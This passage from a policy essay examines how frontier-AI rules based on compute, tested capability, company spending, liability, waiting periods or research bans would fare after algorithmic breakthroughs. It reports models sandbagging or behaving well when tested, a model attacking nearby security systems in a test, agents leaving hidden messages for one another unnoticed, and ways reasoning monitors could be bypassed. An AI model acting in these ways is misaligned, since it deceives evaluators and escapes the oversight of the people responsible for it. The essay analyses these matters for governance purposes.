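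Requiring that an ability be measurable makes sense for a company's testing team but would be risky in a law. OpenAI put several other worrying abilities, such as carrying out a long attack without human direction and undermining the model's safeguards, in a lower category partly because nobody could yet measure them rigorously. A new method might also produce a dangerous ability that is on nobody's list, as happened when underground chemists made new drugs.

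Each area has two thresholds, High and Critical, which describe what a model could do. In biology, a model reaches High if it gives a novice with basic technical training enough help to create a known biological or chemical threat. In cybersecurity, a model reaches Critical if it can find and exploit unknown flaws of every severity "in many hardened real-world critical systems" without human help. It also reaches Critical if it can plan and carry out a new kind of attack on a hardened target when given only a general goal. Neither area's thresholds mention parameters, data or compute.

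These descriptions have to be translated into tests, and much of their precision is lost in the process. No benchmark can directly establish that a model would succeed against "many" critical systems. According to OpenAI's *Path to Astra* (2026), the company combined automated tests with assessments in which experts had the model attack a hardened browser and operating system. Astra found unknown flaws in the browser and combined them into an attack triggered by opening a web file. The attack escaped the sandbox, the sealed area meant to contain hostile code, and ran commands on the computer. The model also found a way to get from an ordinary user account to full control of the operating system. OpenAI judged Astra to be Critical from all of this evidence together, without using a fixed score to decide.

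Under the framework, a model that reaches High needs strong safeguards before release, and one that reaches Critical also needs them during development. But in 2025 OpenAI had not specified which safeguards would be enough at the Critical level, and had committed only to halting development until it did. OpenAI's *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (2026), dated 7 August, announced that the company could not rule out that Astra had reached that level. On 18 August, Axios' *OpenAI to rewrite its safety rules post-Hugging Face* (2026) reported that OpenAI was rewriting the framework. By 1 September OpenAI had concluded that Astra's safeguards were good enough for release. The rule did affect OpenAI's conduct, because the company delayed parts of Astra's development in those weeks. But OpenAI set the standard, judged the model against it and decided on the release,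 whereas a law would normally give at least one of those jobs to someone else.

A rule based on what a system can do would also have to specify what follows from a given test result, because companies disagree about that. In April 2026 the UK AI Security Institute found that OpenAI's GPT-5.5 was the best model at individual hacking tasks. It could also complete a simulated 32-step attack on a corporate network, which would take an expert an estimated 20 hours. Transformer's *GPT-5.5 and the broken state of government evals* described GPT-5.5 as about as good as Anthropic's Mythos at carrying out an attack, or slightly worse. Anthropic had withheld Mythos from the public, but OpenAI released a version of GPT-5.5 to everyone and relied on safeguards to block the most dangerous uses.

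### The White House's secret benchmark

The US government adopted a capability-based trigger on 2 June 2026, in Executive Order 14409. The order, published in the Federal Register as *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (2026), directs agencies to develop a classified benchmark of how well AI models can carry out cyber operations. It doesn't mention training compute. The director of the National Security Agency then decides which models are "covered frontier models". Developers may give the government access to such a model for up to 30 days before they release it to other trusted partners. The order states that it doesn't authorise any mandatory licence.

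The order therefore selects models by their hacking ability, the test and threshold are secret, and participation is voluntary. A model that could help design a pathogen but was poor at hacking would not be covered. The Congressional Research Service's *Controlling Advanced Artificial Intelligence* (2026) points out that the order leaves "covered frontier model" undefined, and that gaps could appear if major developers declined to take part or officials chose narrow criteria.

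An official confirmed on 3 August that the framework was finished but gave no details, according to CBS News' *Trump administration finalizes AI framework, official says*. Two days later, Dahlkamp, Bordelon and Haslett (2026), in *White House AI vetting plan to exempt lower-cost ‘open’ models*, cited three people familiar with the policy who said it would not apply to open-weight models, which anyone can download. That exemption would make coverage depend on how a developer distributes a model as well as on what the model can do. WIRED later reported, according to the Center for AI Safety, that the White House planned to include open-weight models once they reached frontier ability.

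More than 25 organisations from the left and right asked the White House to publish the framework. *A secret AI review framework is an incumbent advantage* (Stan, 2026) reports that officials had shown it only to selected companies and largely left out smaller and open-source developers. The order does let any developer ask whether its model is covered, but a new company might not know it has reason to ask. *The Many Open Questions* (Conner, 2026) reports that in mid-October the framework was still unpublished and it was unclear which models it covered.

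There are good reasons to keep parts of the government's tests secret. Developers can't train a model on questions they have never seen, and a list of realistic hacking tasks could help attackers. The government could still publish the abilities it tests, the consequences of a result and a way to challenge it, just as an examining board can publish its syllabus without revealing the questions.

Secrecy also makes mistakes harder to find. The Federation of American Scientists' *Towards Evidence-Based Frontier AI Safety* (2026) objects that the NSA both sets the standard and judges models against it, so no outside expert can catch its errors. It proposes that federally funded research centres, such as MIT's Lincoln Laboratory, assess the models. These centres have secure facilities and don't rely on AI developers for money.

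### A thousand copies that keep learning

A type (c) breakthrough, a system that keeps learning, is the hardest of the four for a rule of this kind to handle. Suppose a company sells an office assistant that updates its own weights every night from the day's work. A thousand firms install copies. One of them repairs computer networks, and after a year its copy has become extremely good at finding security flaws.

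The legislator's choice of harm and description of the ability both still make sense. A copy that can break into hardened systems fits OpenAI's description of a Critical model, no matter when or where it learned to do so. A capability-based rule is much better than a compute threshold on this point.

The test is where the rule starts to fail. The developer tested the original before selling it and correctly found that it was a poor hacker, but nobody has tested the thousand copies since. If each has only a 0.3% chance of crossing the threshold within a year, and the chances are independent, the probability that at least one crosses it is

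1 − 0.997^1000 ≈ 95%

Inspecting a random sample wouldn't help much. If three of the thousand copies had crossed the threshold, an inspector would have to test about 630 to have a 95% chance of finding at least one. Starting with copies that work on computer networks or in laboratories would take less testing, provided the developer knows what its customers use them for.

Setting the level is also harder, because a system that knows nothing about hacking but could master it in a month may be more dangerous than one that is mediocre at it and never improves. A regulator could require the developer to let a copy practise hacking in a sealed environment and then retest it, which would measure how quickly it learns from that kind of practice. This would also create the dangerous system that the law was meant to prevent, so the sealed environment would have to be very secure.

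Duties that apply before release would come too early to help, and it isn't obvious who should be responsible for duties that apply afterward. The developer may have no right to see what a copy learned from a customer's confidential files, and the customer probably doesn't know how to test it. Resetting every copy would remove the danger but also erase a year of useful learning. OpenAI's Critical level, which requires safeguards during development, suggests a partial solution. A law could treat a system as still under development for as long as it keeps learning. The developer would then have to monitor copies after selling them and might have to limit what they could learn.

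### Why failing a test proves little

Even when a model stays the same, nobody can test it until it exists, and its developer may discover a dangerous ability only when the model is already running inside the company. Testing can itself be dangerous. The July attack on Hugging Face, for example, began in tests of hacking skill.

Developers can reduce this problem by testing during training. Anthropic's 2023 policy required tests every three months and after every fourfold increase in "effective compute", which is training compute adjusted for better methods. After a breakthrough, the compute-based tests could come too late if the company underestimated how much the new method helped. The three-month schedule would work for any method, but a model could improve a lot between two tests if progress were fast enough.

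Results also depend on how hard the testers try. If a model succeeds at a task with probability p on each independent attempt, its chance of at least one success in k attempts is

1 − (1 − p)^k

A model that succeeds 1% of the time has about a 99% chance of at least one success in 500 attempts. In hacking, failed attempts often do the attacker little harm, and one success may be enough. A law therefore has to specify how many attempts, how much computation and which tools a test should allow. As computing gets cheaper, attackers can afford more attempts, so a model that was safely below the threshold on release may later become dangerous without any change to its weights.

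Test results also depend on which version of the model is tested. OpenAI's published hacking scores for Astra are for a version with special access for security work, not the one most customers get. That version has fewer restrictions, so its scores are a better guide to what someone could do with stolen weights. Scores for the ordinary version would better reflect the risk from ordinary customers, so a sensible law would probably require both.

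Small tests are much better at showing that a model is dangerous than at showing that it is safe. One of OpenAI's tests for Astra contains 20 software flaws. If another model tried each flaw once and failed every time, its true success rate on similar flaws could still be as high as 14%, at the usual 95% confidence level. To bring that figure down to 1%, the model would have to fail on every one of about 300 flaws. Serious new flaws are scarce, so testers can't easily find that many.

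A model may also detect that it is being tested and do worse on purpose, or behave better than it would in real use. OpenAI's framework calls this "sandbagging" and suggests either finding a test that overcomes it or assuming a cautious upper limit on what the model can do. Neither is easy to write into law, partly because the limit depends on how much ability the testers think the model is hiding.

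This is less of a problem when the model succeeds. A working attack on a hardened browser proves that the model can produce one, whatever it believed about its situation, but a failed attempt could mean inability, too little effort by the testers or deliberate underperformance. Good behaviour is also hard to interpret. OpenAI tempted models to attack nearby security systems instead of solving an extremely hard assigned task. GPT-5.6 Sol attempted an attack in 56% of tests that simulated the benchmark environment, but Astra never did. Astra may well be better behaved, as OpenAI believes, but a model that recognised the trap would have done the same.

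Legislators can deal with part of this uncertainty by shifting the burden of proof. OpenAI began taking precautions on 7 August, before it had shown that Astra had a Critical ability, because it could not rule one out. A law could apply the same standard by requiring safeguards when it is unclear whether a system has such an ability. Those safeguards would also hinder some harmless users. Axios' *OpenAI to limit access to Astra's most powerful cyber tools* (2026) reported that Astra's safeguards might interrupt legitimate tasks, including some unrelated to cybersecurity.

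### Tests that wear out

In July 2025, when Epoch AI introduced Tier 4 of FrontierMath, a set of extremely hard mathematics problems, the best model solved about 5% of them. In September 2026, GPT-6 Astra scored 97.6% on a revised version, according to the Chinese technology site QbitAI, and Epoch AI declared the tier saturated, meaning too easy to separate the best models. Astra also scored 100% on ExploitBench, which, unlike FrontierMath, tests a dangerous ability: turning known software flaws into working attacks.

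Saturation matters more for some rules than for others. A law that applied to every model scoring above 50% would still apply after scores reached 100%. But a saturated test can't separate a High model from a Critical one, and it is of little use for the EU's criterion, which compares a model with the most advanced ones. The last two kinds of rule need a harder test before the old one reaches its ceiling.

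A test becomes less reliable when its answers get into training data, because a high score may then reflect memory. OpenAI had this concern about ExploitBench, so it built a new version from 20 serious, recently disclosed flaws in V8, the software that runs programs from web pages in Google's Chrome browser. Astra did much better than GPT-5.6 Sol on the new version while using far less text, and it also found and exploited two previously unknown flaws. In this case the old test's result was about right, but the 20 newer flaws are now public too, so a later model may have seen them in training.

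A capability-based law therefore needs people who can write new tests every few months, and their methods are immature. *The California Report on Frontier AI Policy* (Bommasani, Singer and colleagues, 2025), requested by California's governor, noted that AI evaluation lacks a rigorous science. It advised policymakers to be ready to change both what a threshold measures and where it is set.

Anthropic's experience also suggests that fixed capability levels are hard to maintain. When the company revised its policy in early 2026, it acknowledged growing uncertainty about how to measure whether a model had crossed a threshold, especially in biology. The version of its *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) that took effect in July includes regular risk reports, a roadmap for safety work and recommendations for the whole industry. In April, Anthropic had given its Long-Term Benefit Trust, an independent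 body that helps choose the company's directors, the power to approve outside reviewers of those reports. A report has room to explain conflicting evidence that a single score would hide, but it is harder to use as a legal trigger because competent reviewers may disagree about the same report.

### Assumptions about method inside a test

Some measures that look independent of method would stop working if developers built AI differently. Pretraining loss, which OpenAI's chief scientist proposed as one basis for limiting the pace of progress, exists only for models that assign probabilities to what comes next. For diffusion language models, which produce a passage by gradually cleaning up noise, developers can usually estimate only an upper bound on that loss. A system that learned mainly by acting in the world might have no pretraining loss for a law to limit.

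Monitoring can have the same weakness. OpenAI's safeguards for Astra include automatic checks of the model's written reasoning for signs of unauthorised behaviour, which only work if a model reasons in words. In 2024 researchers at Meta described a language model that passed its intermediate steps forward as lists of numbers. It did worse than a model with written reasoning on school mathematics but better on one kind of logic puzzle. If a later version did better at everything, developers would have a strong reason to use it, and a rule requiring them to read a model's reasoning would serve no purpose. OpenAI also checks what the model does, which would still be possible. A law could require developers to detect and stop unauthorised actions without specifying how.

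Even OpenAI's definition of self-improvement relies on present methods. One sign of the Critical level is that AI produces a "generational" improvement, such as the one from o1 to o3, in a fifth of the time equivalent progress took in 2024. A system that improved a little every night would have no distinct generations, so its developer would need another measure, such as how much harder its tasks became each month.

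The most durable tests check a real-world result. If the task is to take control of a protected computer, testers can see whether the AI system has done so, regardless of how the system is designed. These tests cost more than written questions, and for biological weapons nobody can safely run the complete test. Testers have to test parts of the process and use harmless substitutes, which makes the findings less certain for what may be the worst harm on the list.

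### Ability and compute compared

| | Training compute | Tested ability |
|---|---|---|
| Certainty | Developers can calculate a figure, though ways of counting differ | Depends on the test, the effort and expert judgment |
| Cost | Very low | High for serious tests |
| Timing | Known roughly before training | Known only once there is something to test |
| (a) Same ability from less compute | Misses dangerous models | Works, if somebody tests them |
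| (b) Ability from use | Misses part of the ability | Works, if the test allows enough inference compute |
| (c) Systems that keep learning | May miss what they learn after release | Accurate only for the copy and day tested |
| (d) No special chips or large laboratories | Officials may not find the developer | The same problem |

A model's abilities are a better measure of its danger than the compute used to train it, but compute is easier to use in a rule. A company planning a training run needs to know months ahead whether it will have to hire a security team, and it can work that out from a compute threshold. It can't do so very reliably under a capability-based rule, because it may not yet know what its model will be able to do.

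Neither measure does much about type (d). A capability-based law would cover a dangerous model that someone built on a few ordinary computers, and a prosecutor could use the law after the model caused harm. But before then, officials would have little chance of learning that there was a model to test.

### Compute decides who takes the test

A law that bases developers' duties on test results must first specify which developers have to test. Developers have shared well over a million models on Hugging Face alone, and experts can't spend weeks on each one. A law that told every developer of a dangerous model to test it would rely on developers already knowing that their models were dangerous. In *Trust but Verify*, Ziosi (2026) lists which companies to cover among the first decisions California must make in carrying out SB 53, and expects the state to need more capacity for evaluation.

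The usual solution, which Heim and Koessler favour, is to combine the two triggers. Developers must test their models if their training compute or spending on AI exceeds a threshold, and their further duties depend on the results. A model trained with more than 10^25 operations might have to take a day of standard tests. If it did badly on every test of dangerous capabilities, its developer would only have to file the results. Otherwise, experts would examine it more thoroughly, and the developer might have to secure the weights, restrict access or delay the release.

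Missed systems are still a problem. The share of dangerous models that this design covers is

coverage = share selected for testing × share that the tests recognise

Suppose the compute threshold selects 95% of dangerous models and the tests detect 90% of those. The law then covers about 86% of dangerous models. If a type (a) breakthrough reduces the share selected to 30%, coverage falls to 27%, and even perfect tests could raise it only to 30%. Spending on better tests would therefore do little good unless officials also changed the compute threshold.

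Legislators can protect the design by adding triggers for testing other than training compute. One is a company's total spending, which is harder to reduce than the compute for one training run because it includes experiments and failed attempts, although a large enough breakthrough would reduce it too. Another is performance on cheap public benchmarks. A law could require thorough testing of any model whose scores matched those of a model already known to be dangerous, however much compute its training had used. A developer could hide a model by not publishing its scores, but many publish them to attract customers, and most companies need to advertise what their products can do. A serious incident or a warning from an employee could also trigger testing.

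Once officials know which companies to watch, they can use more than periodic tests. *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (Amodei, 2026), by Anthropic's chief executive, proposes that frontier AI laws combine testing and audits with risk assessments, limits on the speed of progress, and "embedded evaluators", outsiders who work inside a company with access much like an employee's. Anthropic has begun working with such evaluators. They could see how a model behaves in daily work, which would help them detect sandbagging and monitor systems that keep learning. They might also hear about a new method while it was still an experiment, months before any model built with it was ready to test.

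## Rules aimed at companies, harms and research

Embedded evaluators can learn about a new method only if the law already covers the company working on it. That is a reason to regulate companies instead of models. Lawmakers can also regulate the harms AI causes or the research that leads to new methods. None of these three kinds of rule needs a compute threshold, but each depends on something else that a discovery could change.

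### A billion dollars a year

In *Entity-Based Regulation in Frontier AI Governance*, Ball and Ramakrishnan (2025) proposed that American laws on frontier AI should apply to companies based on how much they spend. Ball, who had already argued against compute thresholds, wrote the paper for the Carnegie Endowment with the legal scholar Ketan Ramakrishnan. Their sample wording covers any developer that spent more than $1 billion on advanced AI research and development in the previous calendar year, or plans to in the current one. The figure is illustrative, and a legislature could instead count only spending on computation.

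American drug regulators approve one product at a time. That works because a drug takes years to develop, and what the company does after a pill leaves the factory rarely makes the pill more dangerous. Many banking rules apply to the bank as a whole, because its products change constantly and a failure in its internal processes can make a safe product risky overnight. Ball and Ramakrishnan think frontier AI companies are much more like banks.

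Some dangers also don't come from any single model. A company might own a highly capable agent that contains no secret information about pathogens and a weaker model that does, and the two together could be more dangerous than either alone. Or a foreign government might steal an unpublished training method and use it to build powerful models. A conceptual breakthrough usually starts as this kind of secret. A law about models doesn't apply to an idea that nobody has yet used to train one, but a law about companies could require the developer to guard it. Legislators could try to list dangerous algorithms instead, but they would have to describe them in advance, and rivals might learn from the list what to look for.

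Companies are also easier to define than models. Ball and Ramakrishnan suggest a developer could report at regular intervals on any major new abilities in the systems it is training, storing or running, and again before any decision likely to produce a big gain in ability. Nobody would have to decide whether a system that had changed overnight counted as a new model, so this approach works better for continual learning (type (c)) than a test before release.

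A spending trigger also spares legislators from deciding whether small models inherit the duties of a large model that helped create them. Suppose a developer uses a very large model to discover a better architecture, trains a small model with that architecture, and uses the small model to discover a still better one. A compute threshold would require legislators to settle the small models' status, but with a spending trigger, all the models belong to a company that the law already covers. The Claude models that Anthropic trained with fewer than 10^26 operations also belong to a covered company, since Anthropic spends far more than $1 billion a year.

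The sample wording does depend partly on method, though. It defines the relevant research as training models "on extensive, diverse datasets", with deep neural networks as the main example. A company building a system that learned mostly by acting in the world could argue that its spending didn't count. A legislature could fix this by deleting the phrase about datasets.

Companies might also try to split their research among several subsidiaries, each spending less than the limit. Ball and Ramakrishnan reply that courts and regulators have long dealt with such tricks. Banking regulators, for example, check whether the same people control several firms. With so few companies at the frontier, an attempt would be easy to notice.

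### The company below the limit

A spending threshold would not cover a discovery by a small or unknown company. Suppose a firm spends $100 million a year, a tenth of the proposed threshold, and finds a method a hundred times as efficient as everyone else's. It could then do work that would cost its rivals $10 billion, and the law would not apply to it.

The record since 2012 is fairly reassuring about this. Of the three big changes in method, only AlexNet came from outside a well-funded company. No spending trigger would have covered its inventors, but it was mainly large companies that made their method powerful, beginning with Google, which bought the researchers' start-up within months. However, these are only three cases, all from a period when new methods worked best with more computation. If the next method works well on a small scale, its inventors may not need a rich partner.

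Ball and Ramakrishnan accept that their approach would not be enough if dangerous abilities spread widely, and that they have no very good answer to this. Strict limits on who may use or possess a powerful model would threaten personal liberty and might not work without close international cooperation. They would instead spend heavily on protecting critical infrastructure. They want entity-based rules even then, because the largest companies would keep developing the most advanced systems.

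A lower limit would cover more inventors but lose much of the advantage of a higher one. A limit of $10 million would reach many start-ups that do nothing dangerous, leaving officials less time for each company.

### Making developers pay for harm

Liability law doesn't need a definition of AI or a list of companies. Someone harmed by an AI system can sue, and the court asks whether the developer took reasonable care. Ball and Ramakrishnan note that American common law already contains a general duty of reasonable care. SB 1047, the vetoed California bill, would have explicitly required developers to take reasonable care to avoid mass casualties or damage above $500 million. If they failed, the state's attorney general could have sued them for damages.

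A well-known formula, from a 1947 court decision about a runaway barge, expresses the idea. A company is negligent if it leaves out a precaution for which

B < P × L

where B is the cost of the precaution, P is the probability of harm without it, and L is the size of the loss. The formula works for barges, boilers and neural networks alike. If a breakthrough made AI more dangerous, P or L would rise, and the law would demand more expensive precautions without any amendment.

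An unforeseen breakthrough can make it harder to hold a developer liable, because a developer is usually at fault only for harm it could have foreseen. Courts generally ask whether the developer could have foreseen the kind of harm, not the exact way it happened. A company whose new system broke into a hospital's computers could not escape liability merely because the training method was new. It would have a better defence if the system did something that nobody had worried about. Strict liability, which makes a company pay even if it was careful, would remove that defence.

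Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, prefers liability based on fault. Mowshowitz (2026), in *On Dario's Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, quotes him as saying that companies should pay for harm when they "fail to exercise reasonable care", and that obeying an AI law should not protect them from being sued. Amodei also thinks liability is not enough without regulation. Mowshowitz agrees, because a company's incentives don't match the risk it creates for everyone else.

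Suppose releasing a system carries a one-in-a-thousand chance of doing $100 billion of damage. The expected loss is $100 million, so a company that had to bear all of it would find it worthwhile to spend $20 million to remove the risk. But a company with $50 million in assets can't lose more than that, so its own expected loss is only $50,000. Lawyers call such a company judgment-proof. A type (d) breakthrough, which would put powerful AI within reach of anyone with ordinary computers, could create thousands of developers in this position, some of them anonymous.

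Compulsory insurance would help companies pay for the harm they cause. The United States requires nuclear plant operators to carry insurance and to contribute to a shared fund after a serious accident at any operator's plant. But officials can only require insurance from AI developers they know about, and insurers would have no past claims from which to price a new kind of AI. Even the richest company could not compensate people for the worst outcomes that safety researchers fear. Liability is therefore most useful for moderate harms caused by established companies, which are also the developers that regulators are least likely to lose track of.

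### Reporting accidents and near misses

A duty to report incidents can work earlier than liability, because officials can learn from a failure that did little damage. It can also apply however the technology works. American aviation rules, for example, require the operator of any civil aircraft to report an accident, whether the aircraft has propellers or jet engines. An AI law could require developers to report any system that gained access to outside computers without permission. That wording would have covered the July attack on Hugging Face, which California's law probably did not cover.

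Lifland (2026) writes in *Reacting to Dario's "We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2"* that Amodei wants companies to disclose serious incidents publicly and to assess risks whenever they begin training a new frontier model or using one internally. In *The Closing Window*, Barnett also recommends mandatory incident reports, along with reports on capabilities and chip stocks.

The duty is useful only if somebody notices the incident. OpenAI's agents had been leaving messages for one another since May, but staff didn't notice the problem until July. Illinois's 72-hour deadline would have made little difference during those two months. If a breakthrough produced an unfamiliar kind of system, failures might be harder to recognise because staff would not know what normal behaviour looked like.

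After a type (d) breakthrough, many developers might not know about the duty or might ignore it. Lawmakers could reduce this problem by asking victims to report too. A company can report a break-in without knowing who was responsible or what kind of AI they used, and several similar reports might be the first sign that a new method was in circulation.

### Ninety days in law, fourteen in practice

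Reports and lawsuits come after something has gone wrong. Amodei's proposals for slowing AI development would act earlier, while a company is deciding how to use a new model. In a September essay, *We Must Pace the Frontier*, Amodei (2026) argued that developers must slow the improvement of AI so that work on preventing risks can keep up. Amodei's follow-up of 30 November proposed five principles for legislation, including a speed limit on recursive self-improvement.

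The limit would be a waiting period. Häggström (2026) quotes Amodei's proposal in *Dario Amodei quantifies how much Anthropic is willing to pace the frontier*. Amodei considers it harmless that AI companies have used models for years to filter data and speed up calculations, but he sees danger at the other extreme, where models would build their successors without human understanding. To draw a line between the two, a law would bar companies for "perhaps 60 to 90 days" from using a significantly more capable new model to improve future frontier models. A qualified agency could extend the wait substantially. Anthropic has adopted a 14-day wait as an experiment.

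The Straits Times' *Anthropic CEO Amodei outlines plan to put 'speed limit' on AI* (2026) reports that Anthropic may lengthen the period over time. The company also postponed the pretraining of its next model by at least six weeks, from November to January, and will postpone it further if its safety and security work isn't ready. Amodei said the delay had helped staff find and fix more than 18,000 security issues in internal systems.

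Someone would have to specify when such a wait begins. annawang (2026), in *Delaying Internal Deployments Until After X Days of Safety Testing*, a post on LessWrong, suggests that a developer file a hash with an auditor. This is a short fingerprint calculated from the model's exact weights, and it changes if the weights do. The developer could use that version only for safety testing until the wait ended. The wait would initially last 10 days and might rise to 90. It would apply to models substantially more capable than the last one to complete a wait. In an emergency, the auditor could release one version early for a specific purpose, such as stopping another model that was already doing damage.

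The waiting period depends on what the model can do and how the company uses it, which is an advantage when methods change. The wait would be just as long for a model that reached new abilities with a hundredth of the usual compute.

A type (c) breakthrough would cause more trouble. A system that updated its weights every night would get a new fingerprint each time, and under annawang's rule the company could use only frozen versions whose waiting period had ended. That would be workable, but researchers couldn't use whatever the system had learned since those versions were frozen. The post also exempts continued training of a version's own weights. A company might claim that a system improving itself was only continuing its training, so a legislature would have to word that exemption carefully.

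The waiting period would do little about a breakthrough by people, or by a small company that no auditor visits. It also allows a company to keep using its previous best model for research in the meantime, which greatly reduces the delay. Two analyses have estimated how much delay would remain:

| Measure | Lifland: full automation of AI research | Lifland: automation of nearly all white-collar work | Gould and Bostock: superintelligence |
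|---|---|---|---|
| 14-day wait | about 2 weeks | about 4 weeks | 37 days |
| 60-day wait (60 to 90 for Lifland) | about 2 months | 3.5 to 5 months | 126 days |

The last column comes from Gould and Bostock (2026), *A 60-day waiting period would delay ASI by only 126 days*. ASI is artificial superintelligence, meaning AI far more capable than people. The total delay can exceed a single wait because the rule applies again to each new model. Both analyses use a model of AI progress from the AI Futures Project, the forecasting group where Lifland works, so they are not independent. Nobody can yet check their assumptions about how much AI will speed up research, and Lifland calls his results highly uncertain. He estimates that the six-week postponement of pretraining would delay dangerous capabilities by only two or three days, because other research would continue.

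Häggström, a Swedish mathematician, objects that the 14-day delay is far too short for the danger. If six more generations of Claude came between the start of recursive self-improvement and the point at which Anthropic could no longer stop its AI, he says, the delays would add up to 84 days. He had earlier compared AI development to driving in thick fog near the Grand Canyon, where he thinks the driver should stop the car. In his view, a company on course to destroy the world should take any chance to delay that, whether or not its competitors do the same.

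He arrives at 84 days by assuming no progress during the waits, which is deliberately generous to Amodei. But the objection depends mostly on how likely a catastrophe is and on what would happen if one company stopped. Amodei thinks AI can be built safely, says Anthropic would stop if it came to believe otherwise, and fears that authoritarian states would build powerful AI first. Lifland, whose position is between the two, likes waiting periods but wants longer ones, and thinks making the risk very small would take many years and an agreement with China.

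Even the longer wait would give lawmakers little time. European negotiators needed about a year after ChatGPT's release to agree on rules for general-purpose models, even though they were already working on a bill. A four-month delay would be more useful to an agency that could change its rules quickly, or to testers who would otherwise have to examine a model while it was already being used to develop the next one.

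### A treaty against better algorithms

Some proposals would directly restrict the discovery of new methods. In *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence*, Scher, Abecassis and colleagues (2025) drafted a treaty under which the United States and China would lead a worldwide halt to developing more capable general-purpose AI. The researchers work at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, which considers superintelligence a threat to human survival. They accept that governments are not yet willing to sign it.

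The draft would ban training runs above 10^24 operations, a tenth of the European threshold. Runs between 10^22 and 10^24 would need approval and monitoring, and smaller ones would need neither. Anyone with more than 16 of Nvidia's H100 chips, or the equivalent, would have to keep them in a monitored facility. Sixteen such chips cost about $500,000 in 2025. The drafters estimate that they could perform 10^22 operations in about a week and 10^24 in two years.

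These limits would not last if methods kept improving. If efficiency tripled each year, the lowest common estimate, one chip could do the work of those sixteen after about two and a half years. Progress can also come in jumps, with little warning. Scher and colleagues cite an estimate that the transformer alone cut the necessary computation by a factor of 7.2, about two years' worth of ordinary progress. A different approach to AI might need far less computation from the start.

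Article VIII therefore restricts research that would make general-purpose AI much more capable or much cheaper to train, along with research on methods for training it outside monitored facilities. It also covers research on better AI chips and ways of making them. The restrictions could extend beyond neural networks to brain-inspired systems or older logic-based approaches if these seemed likely to lead to superintelligence. Research on particular applications, such as medical diagnosis, would remain legal. An international office would decide which restricted work could continue under monitoring and which was forbidden, and it could revise the categories as the field changed.

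Under Article IX, each country would keep in touch with researchers in neighbouring fields, punish violations, and provide a secure way to report forbidden discoveries made by accident. American and Chinese officials could interview researchers, track where they worked and place auditors in high-risk organisations. Inspectors would also check that the medium-sized training runs used only approved methods, because an unfamiliar method would be evidence of secret research.

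This is the only proposed rule that tries to stop the breakthrough instead of coping with its effects. Whether it could work depends partly on how many resources a discovery takes.

### How much compute an idea needs

If new methods required enormous experiments, limits on computing power would slow research without any need to police ideas. Barnett (2025), in *Compute Requirements for Algorithmic Innovation in Frontier AI Models*, tested this by listing 36 innovations used to pretrain Meta's Llama 3 and DeepSeek-V3, or the earlier models they were based on. He used each innovation's original publication to estimate the total number of operations in its experiments and the speed of the hardware.

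Many of the amounts of computation are tiny by current standards. The experiments in the transformer paper took about 4 × 10^19 operations on one machine with eight chips. That is 1/250 of the draft treaty's threshold for monitoring a single training run. One H100 could perform that many operations in about 11 hours at the speed Scher and colleagues assume.

Nine of the 36 innovations used almost no operations. These were mostly more efficient ways of doing the same mathematics, so their inventors could show that they worked without training a whole model. Some still required a lot of hardware for a short time. ZeRO, a way of dividing a model's memory among many chips, needed roughly the capacity of 50 H100s.

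Barnett then asked which innovations would have been possible under limits on computing resources. Capping each project's total computation at the amount used to train GPT-2 would have ruled out only about half of them, as would capping its hardware at eight H100s. He concludes that only very tight restrictions would slow algorithmic progress dramatically, and that American chip export controls are unlikely to slow such research in rival countries.

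The estimates could be wrong in either direction. They leave out failed experiments and the later work of checking that an idea works in large models. That omission matters if, as Gundlach and colleagues found, the most valuable changes show their full benefit only at scale. But the researchers also had plenty of chips and little reason to use fewer. Under a cap they would have run smaller experiments and might have looked for different ideas, including methods better suited to small computers. The list also covers only pretraining methods that developers of open models had disclosed.

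Among innovations that used a meaningful amount of computation, the total computation required grew by a factor of about 2.5 a year, and the hardware capacity required by about 2.1. If that continued, the median innovation of 2028 would need around 1,000 H100s, and a cap well below the size of a frontier training run might slow research considerably. But part of the growth may have occurred only because researchers use the chips they have. Legislators can't safely assume that the next important idea will need a lot of computation because recent ones used a lot.

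### Changes that governments can't reverse

In *The Closing Window*, Barnett asks whether governments that put off such restrictions could still halt AI development if they later decided it was too dangerous. He does not address whether they should halt it. He starts from a system much like the draft treaty, which he helped to write, and identifies 15 developments that could make that system unworkable.

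He judges four of them reversible, including the growing influence of AI companies and the refusal of states to accept inspections. Six would be difficult to reverse, such as the spread of chips to places where nobody can track them. The remaining five would be almost impossible to undo. Two of these are advances in knowledge, namely steady improvement in algorithms and a new approach that needs much less computation. The others are the creation of a catastrophically dangerous model, its release, and the release of AI that can keep itself running without people.

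These ratings are one researcher's judgments, but the reasoning behind the last group is convincing. Training a frontier model may take 10,000 to 100,000 chips, but running it may take only a few. The weights of the largest open models take up about a terabyte, which fits on an ordinary hard drive. So once a dangerous model exists, governments have to watch far more computers, and no country can prove to another that it has deleted every copy. Ideas are even easier to copy, because people can carry them in their heads.

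Barnett argues that nobody will recognise the point of no return, since researchers can't say in advance how many untracked chips are too many or what a new model will be able to do. He recommends that governments act early with measures that stop short of a halt: tracking chips, keeping their manufacture concentrated in a few places, developing ways to monitor their use, following AI capabilities and talking to rivals. This is a reasonable argument for preparing, even for someone who doubts that a halt will ever be necessary. It is a weaker argument for restricting research now, because the point of no return may also be a long way off.

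### Ideas, free speech and lost benefits

The most obvious problem with limits on research is that violations are hard to detect. A data centre draws a lot of power and produces heat, but a researcher with a new idea may need only a notebook and a few chips. Scher and colleagues reply that inspectors could watch people instead. The leading companies employ roughly 5,000 technical staff, and perhaps only hundreds are critical to progress at the frontier. Most researchers want to obey the law and keep their jobs, so a ban on funding and publishing dangerous work would discourage many of them. Somebody might also notice if a government recruited well-known scientists for a secret project.

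This answer works fairly well for research that continues along present lines, but much less well for an unforeseen breakthrough, which might come from someone outside that group. By the same paper's estimate, millions of people have at least basic technical knowledge of AI, and no agency could interview them all. States may also refuse to let foreign inspectors into classified laboratories. And as Barnett points out, watching human researchers will achieve far less if AI systems learn to do the research themselves.

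A second objection is that the First Amendment to the US Constitution strongly protects publication. Scher and colleagues cite the Atomic Energy Act of 1946, under which information about making nuclear weapons is secret from the moment someone produces it, even if that person has never worked for the government. Lawyers call such information "born secret". Whether this is constitutional is unsettled. In 1979 the government went to court to stop a magazine, *The Progressive*, from printing an article about how a hydrogen bomb works. It dropped the case after similar information appeared elsewhere, so the Supreme Court never ruled.

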